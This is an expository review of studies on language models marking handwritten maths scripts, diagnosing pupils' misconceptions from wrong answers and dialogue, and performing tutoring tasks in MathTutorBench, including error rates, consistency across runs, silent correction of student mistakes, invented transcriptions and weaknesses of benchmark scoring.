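The study compares the models with one set of official marks. It doesn't measure how much two examiners would differ on the same script, so we can't tell whether a 5% error is better or worse than human marking. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* makes that comparison for its computer vision exam, where the best configuration was off by 1.64 points out of 35 on average, while the two human graders differed by 2.61. That is a good result for models, but an instructor who had to pick one of the 171 configurations in advance could expect a larger error.

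Accuracy also depends on how detailed the marking is. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* contains 1,334 homework solutions from a circuit analysis course, which experts marked for five kinds of error. On 513 of them, it compares the experts' marks with those of a graduate teaching assistant and of GPT-5.1 working from Gemini 3 Pro's transcriptions. The model agreed with the experts more often than the teaching assistant did on whether a solution contained any mistake (88% against 84%), but less often on the exact types of error and points to deduct (74% against 81%).

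### Marking the same script again

To test whether a model's marks change from one run to the next, Schaus and Ronval had Gemini 3.8 Flash mark all 435 geometry scripts four times. A script's total differed by an average of 0.58 points out of 40 between two runs, compared with about 1.9 points between Gemini and the examiners. The total was the same every time for 49% of candidates and stayed within a range of 2 points for 87%. The pass or fail result changed between runs for 23 candidates, whose marks averaged 19.9, where the pass mark was 20. Marks varied most on the criteria for a geometry proof in which the model had to judge whether a written argument was sufficient.

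Stable marks can still be wrong. Averaging the four runs gave an error of 1.87 points, almost the same as the best single run at 1.88, so most of the difference between Gemini and the examiners recurs every time, whether the model or the examiners are at fault. Marking a script again is therefore a poor way to find these cases. In Brussels, too, disagreement between repeated marks did not identify the serious errors.

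Some models also mark more consistently than others. Yu and colleagues ran each model three times on the same transcriptions of the 171 difficult calculus answers. GPT-4.1 mini's scores varied about a quarter as much as those of o3-mini, a reasoning model. But reviewers who had a preference usually found o3-mini's marking more accurate.

### Silent correction

One student at Irvine was finding the limit of (x² − x − 6)/|x − 3| as x approaches 3 from above. The student reached the right expression, x + 2, but then wrote 3 + 2 = 6. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini transcribe the page three times. On the third run, it wrote 3 + 2 = 5. A separate call marked the transcription, so the student's mistake would not have reached the marking step.

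They then added an instruction not to correct mathematical or logical errors, and the model stopped correcting them on that page. It still corrected a few on other pages. In one case, a student had written the exponent in a fraction's denominator as 4 − 1, and the model changed it to the correct 4 + 3.

Other experiments also found that the instruction reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tested two small models on transcribing documents with scrambled or altered words. A similar instruction reduced their extra errors on these documents by roughly 30% to 50%, but made them slightly less accurate on clean text. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama gave an instruction to ten open models reading false equations. All ten then changed fewer wrong digits into right ones, but six still did so far more often than their ordinary misreadings would explain.

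Silent correction is hard to remove because the context that causes it also helps models read unclear handwriting. When the researchers cropped each symbol and had the model read it alone, the arithmetic could no longer influence the reading, and six of the ten models stopped meeting the criterion for repairing equations. But the models' exact copying of true equations fell by 24 to 85 percentage points. Fine-tuning three models on equations copied as written, mixed with ordinary handwritten expressions, worked better. Repairs fell by 3 to 6 percentage points and copying of true equations improved, but the reductions in repairs were too uncertain to count as success under the researchers' own definition.

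In the calculus study, the same use of context helped a student. One solution had a fraction with 1 − 2/3 as its denominator, and the minus sign was so faint that it may not have been there. GPT-4.1 mini read it as a minus. Mathpix, a commercial transcription program that reads more literally, read the denominator as the mixed number 1⅔, and its errors on the page cost the student a point. Yu and colleagues praise GPT-4.1 mini for recovering what the student meant. But if the student had left out the sign, the model corrected a mistake. Even with the paper in hand, a marker can't always tell whether the student wrote the sign.

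Kawakatsu and Ishiyama estimate from the results for the ten open models that, if a fifth of answers are wrong, silent correction would turn 2 to 16 of every 1,000 answers from wrong to right. This effect is small compared with the other marking errors in these studies, but no later check of the transcription can reveal it, because the corrected equation is true.

### Invented text

Models sometimes transcribe work that no student wrote. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini could produce a whole solution when an answer box was blank or nearly blank. To prevent this, they printed the words "Solution" and "Final Answer" inside the boxes, so that the model always had something to read, and told it to identify any text in the image. They report that this suppressed the made-up solutions but do not give rates before and after.

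In the Levine study, the invented text sometimes resembled the reference solution and so raised the student's mark. This happened most with blurred or rotated photographs. One student had to compute the projection of one vector onto another and submitted a sideways photograph. The model reported an answer that the student had not written but that was equivalent to the instructor's key, and it marked all the computations as correct. It also noted that the photograph was rotated.

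The prompt in that study included the reference solution while the model was still reading the page, so the model could copy a correct answer. Yu and colleagues prevented this by keeping the reference out of the transcription step, but a model that can solve the question can still invent a good answer, as the blank boxes showed. Levine and colleagues recommend better images. They had added direct file uploads and were considering different cameras and a tool that would let the model rotate a page, but had not yet measured whether accuracy improved.

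Clear photographs would not remove all marking errors, even though Levine and colleagues' tally points to reading as the main obstacle. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* tests this directly, using transcriptions that experts corrected by hand. With these, GPT-5.1 matched the expert deductions exactly on 74.5% of solutions. With Gemini 3 Pro's uncorrected transcriptions, it matched them on 74.3%, even though 38% of those transcriptions contained at least one error. With its own, weaker transcriptions, it matched them on only 62.0%. Better reading therefore helps up to a point, after which accuracy depends on how well the model applies the rubric.

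### Incomplete answers and equivalent forms

Models also make mistakes on pages they have read correctly. Levine and colleagues found that with complex rubrics, models sometimes marked a solution correct when it contained only some of the required elements. Yu and colleagues describe similar leniency towards explanations that follow the familiar steps but contain faulty reasoning.

Splitting a rubric into smaller criteria makes this kind of mistake less likely. Schaus and Ronval illustrate their method with an invented answer to the equation sin²(4x) + cos⁴(2x) = 1. The solution reaches cos²(2x) = 1/3 and takes only the positive square root, so it misses half of one family of solutions. The rubric has a separate 2-point criterion for that case, which mentions both signs. Gemini 3.8 Flash withheld those 2 points and awarded the other 6. With a single criterion for "solves the equation", it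 would have had to give full credit or none. Detailed criteria were not always enough, since GLM was still too generous in analysis.

An earlier study, *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence* (Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk, 2024), tested four ways of marking the scripts of 252 students. Applying a detailed rubric to a whole problem at once often led to bookkeeping errors. Marking the problem in parts was more reliable but missed nuances. Schaus and Ronval's design addresses the bookkeeping errors by having an ordinary program add up the points.

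Models also make the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct answer because it looks different from the reference. One question in the Levine study asked for an error vector without specifying its sign, and the rubric accepted either. GPT-5.1 still marked some sign-reversed answers wrong, and its accuracy on the question fell to 87%, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 96%. Models also rejected rounded decimals where the reference had an exact fraction, because they miscalculated the equivalent value.

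Yu and colleagues tried to fix this by marking each answer twice, once with a fixed list of points and once with a flexible rubric that accepts any sound method, and keeping the higher score. On one question about an infinite series, a student left the sum as (2²/3⁶)/(1 − 2/3), which equals the expected 4/243. The answer got 2 points out of 3 under the fixed rubric and 3 under the flexible one, and the teaching assistant also gave it 3. Across four of the harder quizzes, keeping the higher score brought the marks closer to the assistants' than either rubric did alone.

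This result is less impressive than it looks, because taking the higher of two scores can only raise marks. The system's marks were below the assistants' on average, so almost any change that raised them would have reduced the gap. If a model is already lenient, the same rule would make its marks less accurate.

Some unfair deductions were easier to fix. One student began an integration by parts with the wrong choice of terms, abandoned it and then solved the problem correctly. GPT-4.1 mini deducted a point for the abandoned attempt. When Yu and colleagues told it not to penalise false starts that the student later corrected, it gave full marks.

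### Sending some scripts to a person

The remaining remedy is for people to mark the scripts the model is most likely to get wrong. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* reports a promising trial of this on 821 solutions. The researchers collected common transcription errors from earlier pages, and GPT-5.1 looked for them in every solution that had lost points. It sent the doubtful cases to a teaching assistant and re-marked the others itself. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the handwriting, people had to mark only 3.3% of solutions, and exact agreement with the experts rose from 69.9% to 74.4%. When GPT-5.1 read it, people had to mark 4.4%, and agreement rose from 66.9% to 75.8%.

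The procedure skipped solutions that had received full marks, because most of the transcription errors the researchers saw cost students points. But if the model silently corrected the only mistake on a page, or invented a correct answer, the page would get full marks and no person would check it.

Other designs need far more human work. Levine and colleagues describe an earlier calculus grader that used a confidence measure to decide which items needed checking, and people had to review 70% of all items. Kortemeyer and colleagues found that their system was precise in identifying scripts that deserved to pass, but that people still had to mark the failing ones. Under that policy, examiners on the Belgian exam would have had to mark 35% of the trigonometry scripts and 60% to 66% of the scripts in each of the other three subjects. Checking only the scripts near the pass mark would take much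 less work and would catch most of the reversed results on that exam. It would miss a large error on a script further from the pass mark, such as the blank answer that an examiner had accidentally given full marks.

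## Can a model tell which misconception caused a wrong answer?

A pupil who answers 3 + 4 × 2 with 14 instead of 11 may be working from left to right, or she may believe that addition comes before multiplication. Either way, she adds 3 and 4 and then multiplies by 2, so the answer alone doesn't show which misconception she has. A teacher would want to know, because in the first case she has no rule for the order of operations, and in the second she has the rule backwards.

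Another question can distinguish the two misconceptions. On 2 × 3 + 4, a pupil who works from left to right writes 10, and a pupil who adds first writes 14. But 10 is also the correct answer, so it could come from a pupil who knows the rules and slipped on the earlier question. The expression 2 + 3 × 4 + 1 distinguishes all three pupils, because it gives 21 from left to right, 25 with addition first and 15 when worked correctly.

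Models are good at identifying the misconception behind a wrong answer when they choose from a short list and have trained on other pupils' answers to the same questions. They do much worse on unfamiliar questions. The models' limitations are only part of the reason, because a wrong answer or a few lines of conversation may not contain enough information to identify the misconception.

### Keeping several diagnoses open

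*Probe Before You Preach*, by a mathematics teacher in Hangzhou and an engineer in Shanghai, proposes to stop forcing one diagnosis from one answer. Its main example is a pupil who writes (−2)² = −4. She may have squared 2 and put the minus sign back, or she may have multiplied −2 by 2. An obvious follow-up, (−2)³, has the same weakness as 2 × 3 + 4, because a pupil who makes the sign error still gets the correct answer, −8. A better follow-up is (−3)², which distinguishes all three methods because the correct one gives 9, the sign error gives −9 and the multiplication gives −6.

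Coincidences like this may not be rare. For one form of equation with fractions, the two researchers found that a pair of faulty rules gives the same wrong answer in 12 of 54 combinations of small whole numbers. Nobody has measured how often this happens in real classwork.

In their method, a model first scores every possible cause, including a slip, and keeps those that pass a cut-off. They set the cut-off using cases with known diagnoses, so that the true cause is kept at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. If one cause remains, the tutor treats it as a tentative diagnosis. If several remain, a program changes one number in the original problem to make a new question, works out the answer that each candidate rule and the correct rule would give, and rejects any question on which two of the answers are the same. If no cause remains, or no question can distinguish the candidates, the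 case goes to a teacher.

The mathematics behind this has been proved under stated assumptions. Suppose the two rules for (−2)² are equally likely and there is a 20% chance that the pupil merely slipped. Each rule then has a 40% chance of being the cause, so no model that sees only the question and the answer can be right more than 40% of the time. Longer reasoning doesn't raise that limit, because it adds no information about the pupil. Seeing her working, her earlier answers or her answer to a new question would add information. Suppose the three explanations predict different answers to a new question, and she gives the answer predicted by the true one 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time. A reply of −9 then raises the probability of the sign error from 40% to 92%.

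The 90% guarantee holds on average across a topic, for pupils who resemble those in the cases with known diagnoses, but it does not apply to any particular child. The calculation also fails if the true cause is missing from the list.

There is no evidence yet that the method diagnoses real pupils better than a model's first guess. The two researchers withdrew their performance tables because the script behind them contained the results as fixed numbers instead of calculating them. The 186 students in their project files are synthetic, and the classroom trial is still only planned. The researchers also compared the 28 faulty rules they had programmed with the Eedi misconceptions the rules were supposed to represent, and found that seven matched, eleven matched in part and ten did not.

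### Matching wrong options to misconceptions

Most tests of diagnosis show the model one answer from a pupil and give it one attempt to identify the misconception. The largest set of misconceptions comes from Eedi, which writes multiple-choice questions so that each wrong option should attract pupils with a particular misconception. Data Analytics Lab's *Kaggle Eedi 参加記録*, a Japanese company's account of entering Eedi's 2024 competition, reproduces an example. The correct answer to 5 × 4 + 6 ÷ 2 is 23, but a pupil who works from left to right gets 13.

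Eedi had thousands of such options, but few were labelled with the misconception they revealed. Eedi's *From Wrong Answers to Real Insights* explains that labelling by hand was slow and inconsistent, so the company asked competitors to build systems that would do it. Each system received a question with one wrong option and ranked the misconceptions on a long list. It scored 1 if it ranked the right one first, a half if second, a third if third, and so on down to 25th place, and nothing below that. This measure is a form of mean average precision, called the "ranking score" here.

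The competition was hard because there were few examples of each misconception. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) reports 4,338 labelled options in the data for 2,587 misconceptions, an average of fewer than two each. Many misconceptions in the test never appeared in training, so a system could not simply memorise what each one looked like.

The winning systems worked in two stages. In the retrieval stage, a model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings, and picks out the misconceptions closest to the question and its wrong option. In the reranking stage, a larger model reads this shortlist and reorders it. The winning team trained its retrieval models on about 1,800 real examples and 10,000 synthetic ones, and had Claude write a short explanation of how a pupil might have reached the wrong option. Explanations also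 helped a competitor who won an efficiency prize with a tiny model and no extra training. Retrieval improved considerably when a larger model first explained each misconception.

Because these systems compare meanings, they can pick a misconception they have never seen an example of, but they are still often wrong. Among the 1,449 teams in the standings on a contest-tracking site, CLIST's *Eedi* (2024), the 13th-placed team scored 0.56 and the 225th scored 0.45. A score of 0.56 means that the system's first choice was right at most 56% of the time. The third-placed team adjusted its scores for unseen misconceptions to suit the mix in the test set. This helps in a competition but would be hard to do for a class whose mix of misconceptions is unknown.

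The task involves no pupils, so even a perfect score would show only that a system can work out which misconception the question's writer had in mind. Eedi acknowledges in *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* that pupils also choose wrong options because they slip, guess or have stopped paying attention. A pupil who ticked 13 at random would receive the same label as one who always works from left to right.

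### Thousands of explanations, fifteen questions

The 2025 follow-up competition, MAP (Charting Student Math Misunderstandings), added pupils' written explanations of why they chose an option. *Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions* reports that the data contain 36,695 explained responses from pupils aged 9 to 14. Fifteen annotators with tutoring experience decided whether each explanation was correct, whether it contained one of the expected errors and, if so, which. The Learning Agency's *Case Study* (2025) reports that more than 1,850 teams took part and that the top ranking scores, which count only a system's first three guesses, were above 0.948. A system with that score puts the right label first for roughly 90% to 95% of pupils.

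Every leading team fine-tuned large existing LLMs, training them further on the competition's data, and combined several models' predictions. The winners put an explanation and all its possible labels into one input, and set up the model to score each label against the explanation independently of the other labels. The runners-up averaged several models' predictions and trained a new model on both the averages and the annotators' labels. An averaged prediction can show that two labels are both plausible, which helps when the annotators were unsure. To save time, the third-placed team ran its largest models only on explanations for which smaller models' predictions were uncertain.

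These systems may not work as well on new questions. The training data and both test sets use the same 15 questions, so teams could restrict their predictions for each question to labels that had already occurred for it. The Learning Agency acknowledges this limitation and recommends testing the best systems on questions they haven't seen. The result is still useful to a company that gives the same questions to thousands of pupils, but it is weak evidence of how well the systems would do on a question a teacher has just written.

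The questions also limit what can be diagnosed. Eedi's Simon Woodhead told Mollenkamp that the competition defined "misconception" more broadly than the company normally does. Jim Malamut, the Stanford researcher who criticised the questions, would prefer to show pupils someone else's working on a fraction sum and ask whether they agree with it and where it goes wrong.

A high average can also hide failures on the pupils who most need a diagnosis. In a set of 20,964 of these responses, *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* counts only 343 in which a pupil chose the right option for a wrong reason. A system could miss all of them and lose less than two percentage points. *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a follow-up study, found that these cases are concentrated in two of the 15 questions. Its researchers generated diagnostic follow-up questions for seven such responses, much as *Probe Before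 You Preach* recommends, but have not yet put them to any pupils.

### Fifty-five algebra misconceptions

*A Benchmark for Math Misconceptions* (Otero, Druga and Lan, 2024) collects 55 errors and misconceptions in school algebra from 145 sources in published research. It gives four examples of each, 220 in all. Each example is a question with a wrong answer that earlier researchers had traced to that error or misconception.

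GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, was given descriptions of all 55 misconceptions with one labelled example of each, then asked to label new examples. Over 100 rounds, it was right 53% of the time, compared with about 2% for random guessing. When the test examples all came from one topic, it was right 74% of the time. When the test covered every topic, it found 77% of the misconceptions about number operations but only 19% of those about ratios and proportion.

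Otero and colleagues then asked two experienced algebra teachers to review the model's labels that had been marked wrong. In the test across all topics, the teachers accepted 687 of these 2,587 labels, usually because the pupil's answer fitted more than one misconception or because one misconception was a special case of another. For example, the benchmark has separate entries for pupils who struggle with dependent and independent variables and for pupils who struggle with the various meanings of variables. Counting the accepted labels as correct raised accuracy from 53% to 65% across all topics, and from 74% to 84% within a topic.

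Otero and colleagues report the 84% figure in their abstract, but it is generous. The teachers reviewed only the model's misses, so their review could raise the score but never lower it. If they had also reviewed the successes, they might have found other answers that fitted several misconceptions, where the model matched the official label partly by luck. The review is better evidence about the benchmark than about the model. Teachers accepted a quarter of the diagnoses marked wrong, so a benchmark with one right answer per item cannot measure diagnosis precisely.

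Newer results cover both the MAP explanations and the algebra misconceptions. *Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions* compares models that only received instructions with models trained on labelled examples. It also uses distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's predictions as well as from the human labels. The researchers then trained the small model again on the roughly 10% of examples that the larger model had found hardest. The table gives the percentage of items on which each model's first choice was right.

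| Model | MAP explanations | 55 algebra misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, instructions only | 72.3 | 67.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, instructions only | 69.1 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, fine-tuned | 90.1 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 89.9 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, distilled | 92.0 | 84.4 |

A model small enough to run on a school's own computers therefore beat GPT-5 by a wide margin on the MAP data, where it had trained on other pupils' explanations of the same questions. The algebra column is less reliable. GPT-5's score matches 149 right answers out of 220, while all but one of the trained models' scores are exact multiples of 1/64, so the two groups seem to have been tested on different sets of questions. With only 64 questions, the distilled model's lead over the much larger Qwen2.5-72B would be two answers.

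GPT-5 scored 67.7% and GPT-4 Turbo 53%, but their instructions differed, so the gap is only a rough sign of progress. Lee and colleagues tested small models without special training on a list of the same length, and these did worse than both models in the table that had only instructions.

### Diagnosing from a conversation

A conversation should make diagnosis easier than a single answer, since the pupil says more. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (2026) describes a system that Eedi's researchers built for diagnosing misconceptions from conversations. One model proposes a misconception, a retrieval step finds the closest entries on Eedi's list of misconceptions, and another model reranks them, because retrieval tends to match words more than ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved the right misconception up to first place in 73 of 229 reranked cases. Fine-tuned open models a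 tenth of the size did better.

Cohn and colleagues asked less of their models, which had only to say what kind of difficulty a pupil was having, without naming the misconception. The conversations came from Third Space Learning, which tutors schoolchildren online in Britain and the United States. The researchers drew 5,000 transcripts in which a pupil had not completed a learning objective and had Claude Sonnet 5 find the wrong answer in each. They discarded 1,146, mostly because the software had confused the speakers or the wrong answer was hard to pin down. They used 330 of the rest to refine their instructions over about ten rounds, then chose 100 new excerpts for the test.

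Two researchers who knew the coding scheme labelled the 100 excerpts separately. They disagreed on 29 and settled these by going back to the transcripts, without seeing any model's labels. The table shows how many excerpts ended up in each category.

| Category | Meaning | Excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The pupil says she doesn't know, or reports a technical problem | 14 |
| Misattribution | She uses numbers or context from a different problem | 8 |
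| Operator selection | She chooses the wrong operation, such as multiplying instead of dividing | 6 |
| Conceptual gap | Her reasoning shows a wrong idea, such as 0 × n = n | 45 |
| Procedural slip | She has the right method but carries it out wrongly | 6 |
| Not applicable | The excerpt holds too little information for a diagnosis | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 labelled the same excerpts three times each, using the full coding scheme, 17 worked examples and the conversation up to the wrong answer. The majority label counted as the model's answer.

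| Comparison | Cohen's kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The two human raters, before discussion | 0.588 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and the human reference | 0.597 | 0.464 to 0.709 |
| Claude Opus 5 and the human reference | 0.559 | 0.427 to 0.685 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and the human reference | 0.524 | 0.385 to 0.640 |
| Majority of the three models and the human reference | 0.568 | 0.430 to 0.688 |
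| GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.781 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 | 0.770 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | 0.755 | – |

The models agreed with one another much more than with the human reference. A newer model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 0.594 with maximum reasoning, so extra reasoning did not close the gap. *Probe Before You Preach* would predict this if the missing information is about the pupil.

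Whatever the true category, the models' most common wrong label was "conceptual gap". The three models gave 18 labels to the six procedural slips, of which 4 were right and 11 were "conceptual gap". The models also declined to diagnose less often than the human reference, choosing "not applicable" for 9% or 10% of the excerpts, compared with 21%. In one excerpt, a pupil worked correctly through two steps of a division before the recording became unclear, and her final answer was lost. All three models diagnosed a conceptual gap, although nothing in the transcript supports that diagnosis.

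Before their discussion, the two raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.588, about the same as the models' agreement with the reference. The study therefore does not show whether a model diagnoses as well as one trained person working alone. The reference came from the raters' own labels, so each rater would match it more closely than they matched each other. If the discussion had favoured them equally often, each rater's first labels would agree with the reference on about 85 of the 100 excerpts, a kappa of nearly 0.8. That figure favours the raters because it partly compares them with themselves. A fair comparison would need a third person who had no part in making the reference, and the study did not include one.

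The low agreement among the human raters matters less for the main claim, that agreement among models is not evidence that they are right. If the models agreed because they had found the correct diagnosis, their majority vote should match the reference better than any single model does, but it did slightly worse than Gemini alone. The reference could still be wrong in places. The raters settled their disputes without seeing the models' labels, which kept the reference independent, but nobody then checked whether the models were right when they unanimously disagreed with it. Otero and colleagues did check disputed cases, and their teachers sided with the model in a quarter of them.

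The excerpts were also harder to categorize than a typical tutoring session, because Cohn and colleagues deliberately chose more excerpts from categories that are difficult to tell apart. That probably lowered everyone's agreement. For the same reason, the count of 45 conceptual gaps doesn't show how often pupils have them.

One tutor the researchers interviewed pointed out that a wrong label can lead a teacher to waste lesson time reteaching a skill the pupil already has, or to treat a real misconception as a slip and leave it uncorrected. The study did not measure how often either happens in practice.

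### Working forwards from the misconception

A diagnosis can also be tested by applying the supposed misconception to the question, as BUGGY did, to see whether it leads to the pupil's answer. Ross and Andreas use this idea to train models without any examples of real pupils' errors. Suppose a model proposes 17 as a wrong answer for the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10. The method then infers a misconception that would explain the answer, such as believing that the range is the largest number, and answers the question again as a pupil with that misconception would. If the answer is again 17, the example counts more heavily in training. A vague diagnosis, such as "does not subtract the smallest from the largest", usually fails the check because it could lead to many answers.

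They tested models on Eedi questions held out from training. In one test, the model received a misconception and had to choose the wrong option it leads to. In the other, it received a wrong option and had to describe the misconception behind it in its own words, and a program then ranked the misconceptions on Eedi's list by their similarity to that description. The table compares the results of both tests with how often the models answered the questions correctly.

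| Model | Solves the question (%) | Picks the option the misconception leads to (%) | Ranking score for naming the misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.4 | 66.3 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4o | 85.0 | 64.1 | 0.259 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.1 | 40.6 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the new method | 69.4 (before training) | 44.4 | 0.204 |

GPT-4.1's first choice of misconception was right at most 27% of the time. Some misses may be due to the program, since it could place a sound description in unusual words far from the official one. The 13th-placed competition team's score of 0.56 is not directly comparable, because that team could train on Eedi's labels and faced different test questions. Still, the gap suggests that much of the competition systems' ability to identify pupils' errors comes from labelled examples rather than general skill at mathematics. The new training method improved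 Llama's results only slightly, raising its ranking score from 0.178 to 0.204 and its accuracy at picking the pupil's option from 40.8% to 44.4%.

Other researchers write the faulty rules as programs, which makes the check exact. The programs in Chen and colleagues' *MalruleLib* also print each faulty step and apply the same rule to differently worded questions, which fixed collections of wrong explanations cannot do. Liu and colleagues programmed a set of algebra errors from an older catalogue in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026). One rule adds the number outside a bracket instead of multiplying by it, and another multiplies only the constant inside the bracket.

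With rules in this form, anyone can work out which questions won't distinguish two misconceptions. For 2(3x + 2), both rules give 3x + 4 instead of the correct 6x + 4. For 2(3x + 5), they give 3x + 7 and 3x + 10 instead of the correct 6x + 10, so a tutor who set this question would learn which error the pupil was making. As with BUGGY, though, a program can only recognise errors that somebody has written down.

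LLMs can produce errors that nobody has catalogued, but they have trouble continuing faulty reasoning without correcting it. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models wrong solutions written by GPT-3.5 playing a pupil, with the final answers removed. They told the models to continue in the same way without correcting anything.

| Model | Reaches the pupil's wrong answer (%) | Reaches the correct answer instead (%) |
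|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.6 | 70.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0 | 34.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 50.6 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned for the task | 70.2 | 4.6 |

Although Opus 4.6 was one of the most capable models in the test, it was one of the worst at following a pupil's mistaken reasoning to its conclusion. Five worked examples raised its score only to 25.7%. A tutor that can't follow this reasoning can't check its own diagnosis. However, the instruction to preserve mistakes is unusual, and a model may do better at explaining an error than at reproducing it.

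Ikram and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 generate up to twelve lines of reasoning for each wrong answer. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, her husband adds 5, she uses 3 and 12 are left. The pupil was asked how many spoons were in the package and answered 4 instead of 10. A child could get 4 by subtracting both 5 and 3 from 12. In one attempt, the model worked out that the answer was 10, then subtracted 6 for no reason to arrive at 4. Another model, acting as a judge, gave 23.8% of the 26,584 attempts its lowest realism score, which includes explanations forced in this way.

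The researchers then kept only the attempts that the judge found realistic and from which the fine-tuned Llama model could recover the wrong answer. The Llama check passed 42.9% of attempts, but Llama recovers the answer from only 70% of the original solutions, so it probably rejected some good attempts. Of the 1,848 wrong answers with at least one surviving explanation, 52.6% had two or more that rested on different mistakes. This is the closest thing to an estimate of how often a wrong answer has several possible causes. It covers only arithmetic word problems. An LLM also judged whether the explanations were realistic and whether they differed, so the estimate counts causes that a model finds plausible, and some of these may be ones no child would think of.

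## How models perform across the tasks of a tutor

A tutor has to solve the problem, check the student's work, find the mistake and reply in a way that helps the student correct it. A model's skill at one of these tasks is only weakly related to its skill at the others. Some models solve nine in ten word problems but often fail to find the wrong step in a student's solution, and training that improves a model's replies can make it worse at locating errors. The size of these gaps is uncertain because there is no single right way to reply to a student. In one experiment, the same conversations had a success rate of 42% under one scoring rule and 81% under another.

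### Seven tasks in MathTutorBench

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on seven tasks, mostly with school word problems from GSM8K. Two tasks concern the mathematics itself. In problem solving, the model has to reach the right number. In Socratic questioning, it has to break a problem into guiding questions. The score for this task (BLEU) measures how far the model's wording overlaps with a reference list of questions. Equally good questions worded differently score lower, so this score is weak evidence of teaching skill.

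Three tasks concern the student's work: judging whether a solution is correct, giving the number of the first wrong step (or 0 if there is none), and solving a problem after reading a conversation in which the student proposed a wrong answer. The tasks use correct solutions and wrong ones in which Daheim and colleagues had teachers mark the first error.

The other two tasks test scaffolding, the hints and questions that help a student continue without giving away the answer. The model writes the tutor's next message in a conversation. One prompt asks for a useful and caring reply, and a more detailed one asks the model to guide the student one question at a time.

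Macina and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of replies to score these messages, with questions and hints scoring higher than messages that contain part of the solution. In a test on 482 pairs, it scored an expert teacher's reply above a novice's 84% of the time, while general-purpose LLM judges did so less than 70% of the time. The "win rate" in the table is the share of a model's messages that this scorer rated above a human teacher's message in the same conversation. All figures are percentages.

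| Model | Solves the problem | Judges correctness (F1) | Locates the mistake | Solves it after a student's wrong answer | Win rate, short prompt | Win rate, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 94 | 75 | 57 | 74 | 64 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91 | 71 | 56 | 19 | 63 | 70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90 | 67 | 37 | 84 | 50 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 88 | 43 | 47 | 49 | 6 | 7 |
| SocraticLM 7B | 73 | 5 | 39 | 23 | 39 | 39 |
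| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 63 | 29 | 9 | 61 | 67 |
| ScienceTutor 7B | 62 | 66 | 29 | 16 | 37 | 48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 67 | 41 | 13 | 64 | 63 |

In the task of judging correctness, half of the solutions are wrong, so a model that gave the same verdict every time could reach an F1 of 67. Only LearnLM and Llama 3.1 70B scored higher. The location task appears to have the same share of wrong solutions. If so, a model that always answered 0 would be right half the time, and only those two models did better.

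Llama 3.1 70B solved 91% of problems on its own but only 19% after reading a student's wrong answer. It may have adopted the student's error. It may also have replied as a tutor would, with a question instead of a full solution, which the scoring would count as a failure. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by only six points in the same situation.

### What the scaffolding score rewards

One published example shows a weakness in the win rate. In the problem, Margaret wants two sandwiches for each of 24 people, and 12 mini croissants cost $8. The student correctly works out that she needs 48 sandwiches but allows two croissants for each sandwich, and so answers $64 instead of $32.

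With the short prompt, LearnLM's reply was praise for the student's "fantastic approach", and it scored −5.09, the lowest score in the example. With the detailed prompt, SocraticLM's reply was a question about how many croissants each sandwich requires, which directly addresses the mistake, and it scored 7.66. LearnLM's reply with the detailed prompt was a question about why the student had multiplied 24 by 2, and it scored 7.47. Macina and colleagues describe this question as prompting the student to reflect on the exact step with the error, but that step is correct. The scorer gave a high score to a probing question about a step that had no mistake.

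A human teacher's reply, which gave away that Margaret needs four dozen croissants, scored −1.91. A model can therefore beat teachers on win rate by withholding answers more consistently than they do, whether or not withholding is the right decision. *tutormoments preview*, a 2026 paper from the research institute Ai2, criticises MathTutorBench and MRBench, a collection of rated tutoring replies, for favouring hints over answers without considering whether a hint suits the moment. Ai2 instead replays moments from real tutoring sessions with children in grades 2 to 7. Half the moments call for more help and half for letting the child do more of the thinking, so a model that always offers hints would be right only about half the time.

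Models can also ask questions instead of teaching. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) describes models that ask "Would you like to try another problem?" when their instructions call for a practice problem or a direct explanation.

Most models did worse in longer conversations. In conversations averaging nearly six turns, Llama 3.1 70B's win rate with the short prompt fell from 63% to 49%, while LearnLM's stayed at about 65%.

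### The trade-off between mathematics and teaching

Macina and colleagues conclude that specialising a model for either mathematics or teaching makes it somewhat worse at the other. Their best evidence is a pair of related models. Qwen2.5-Math solved 88% of the problems but almost never beat a teacher's reply. SocraticLM, a version of Qwen2.5-Math trained on tutoring conversations, beat the teacher's reply 39% of the time but solved only 73% of the problems. It was also worse than Qwen2.5-Math at all three tasks that involve the student's work.

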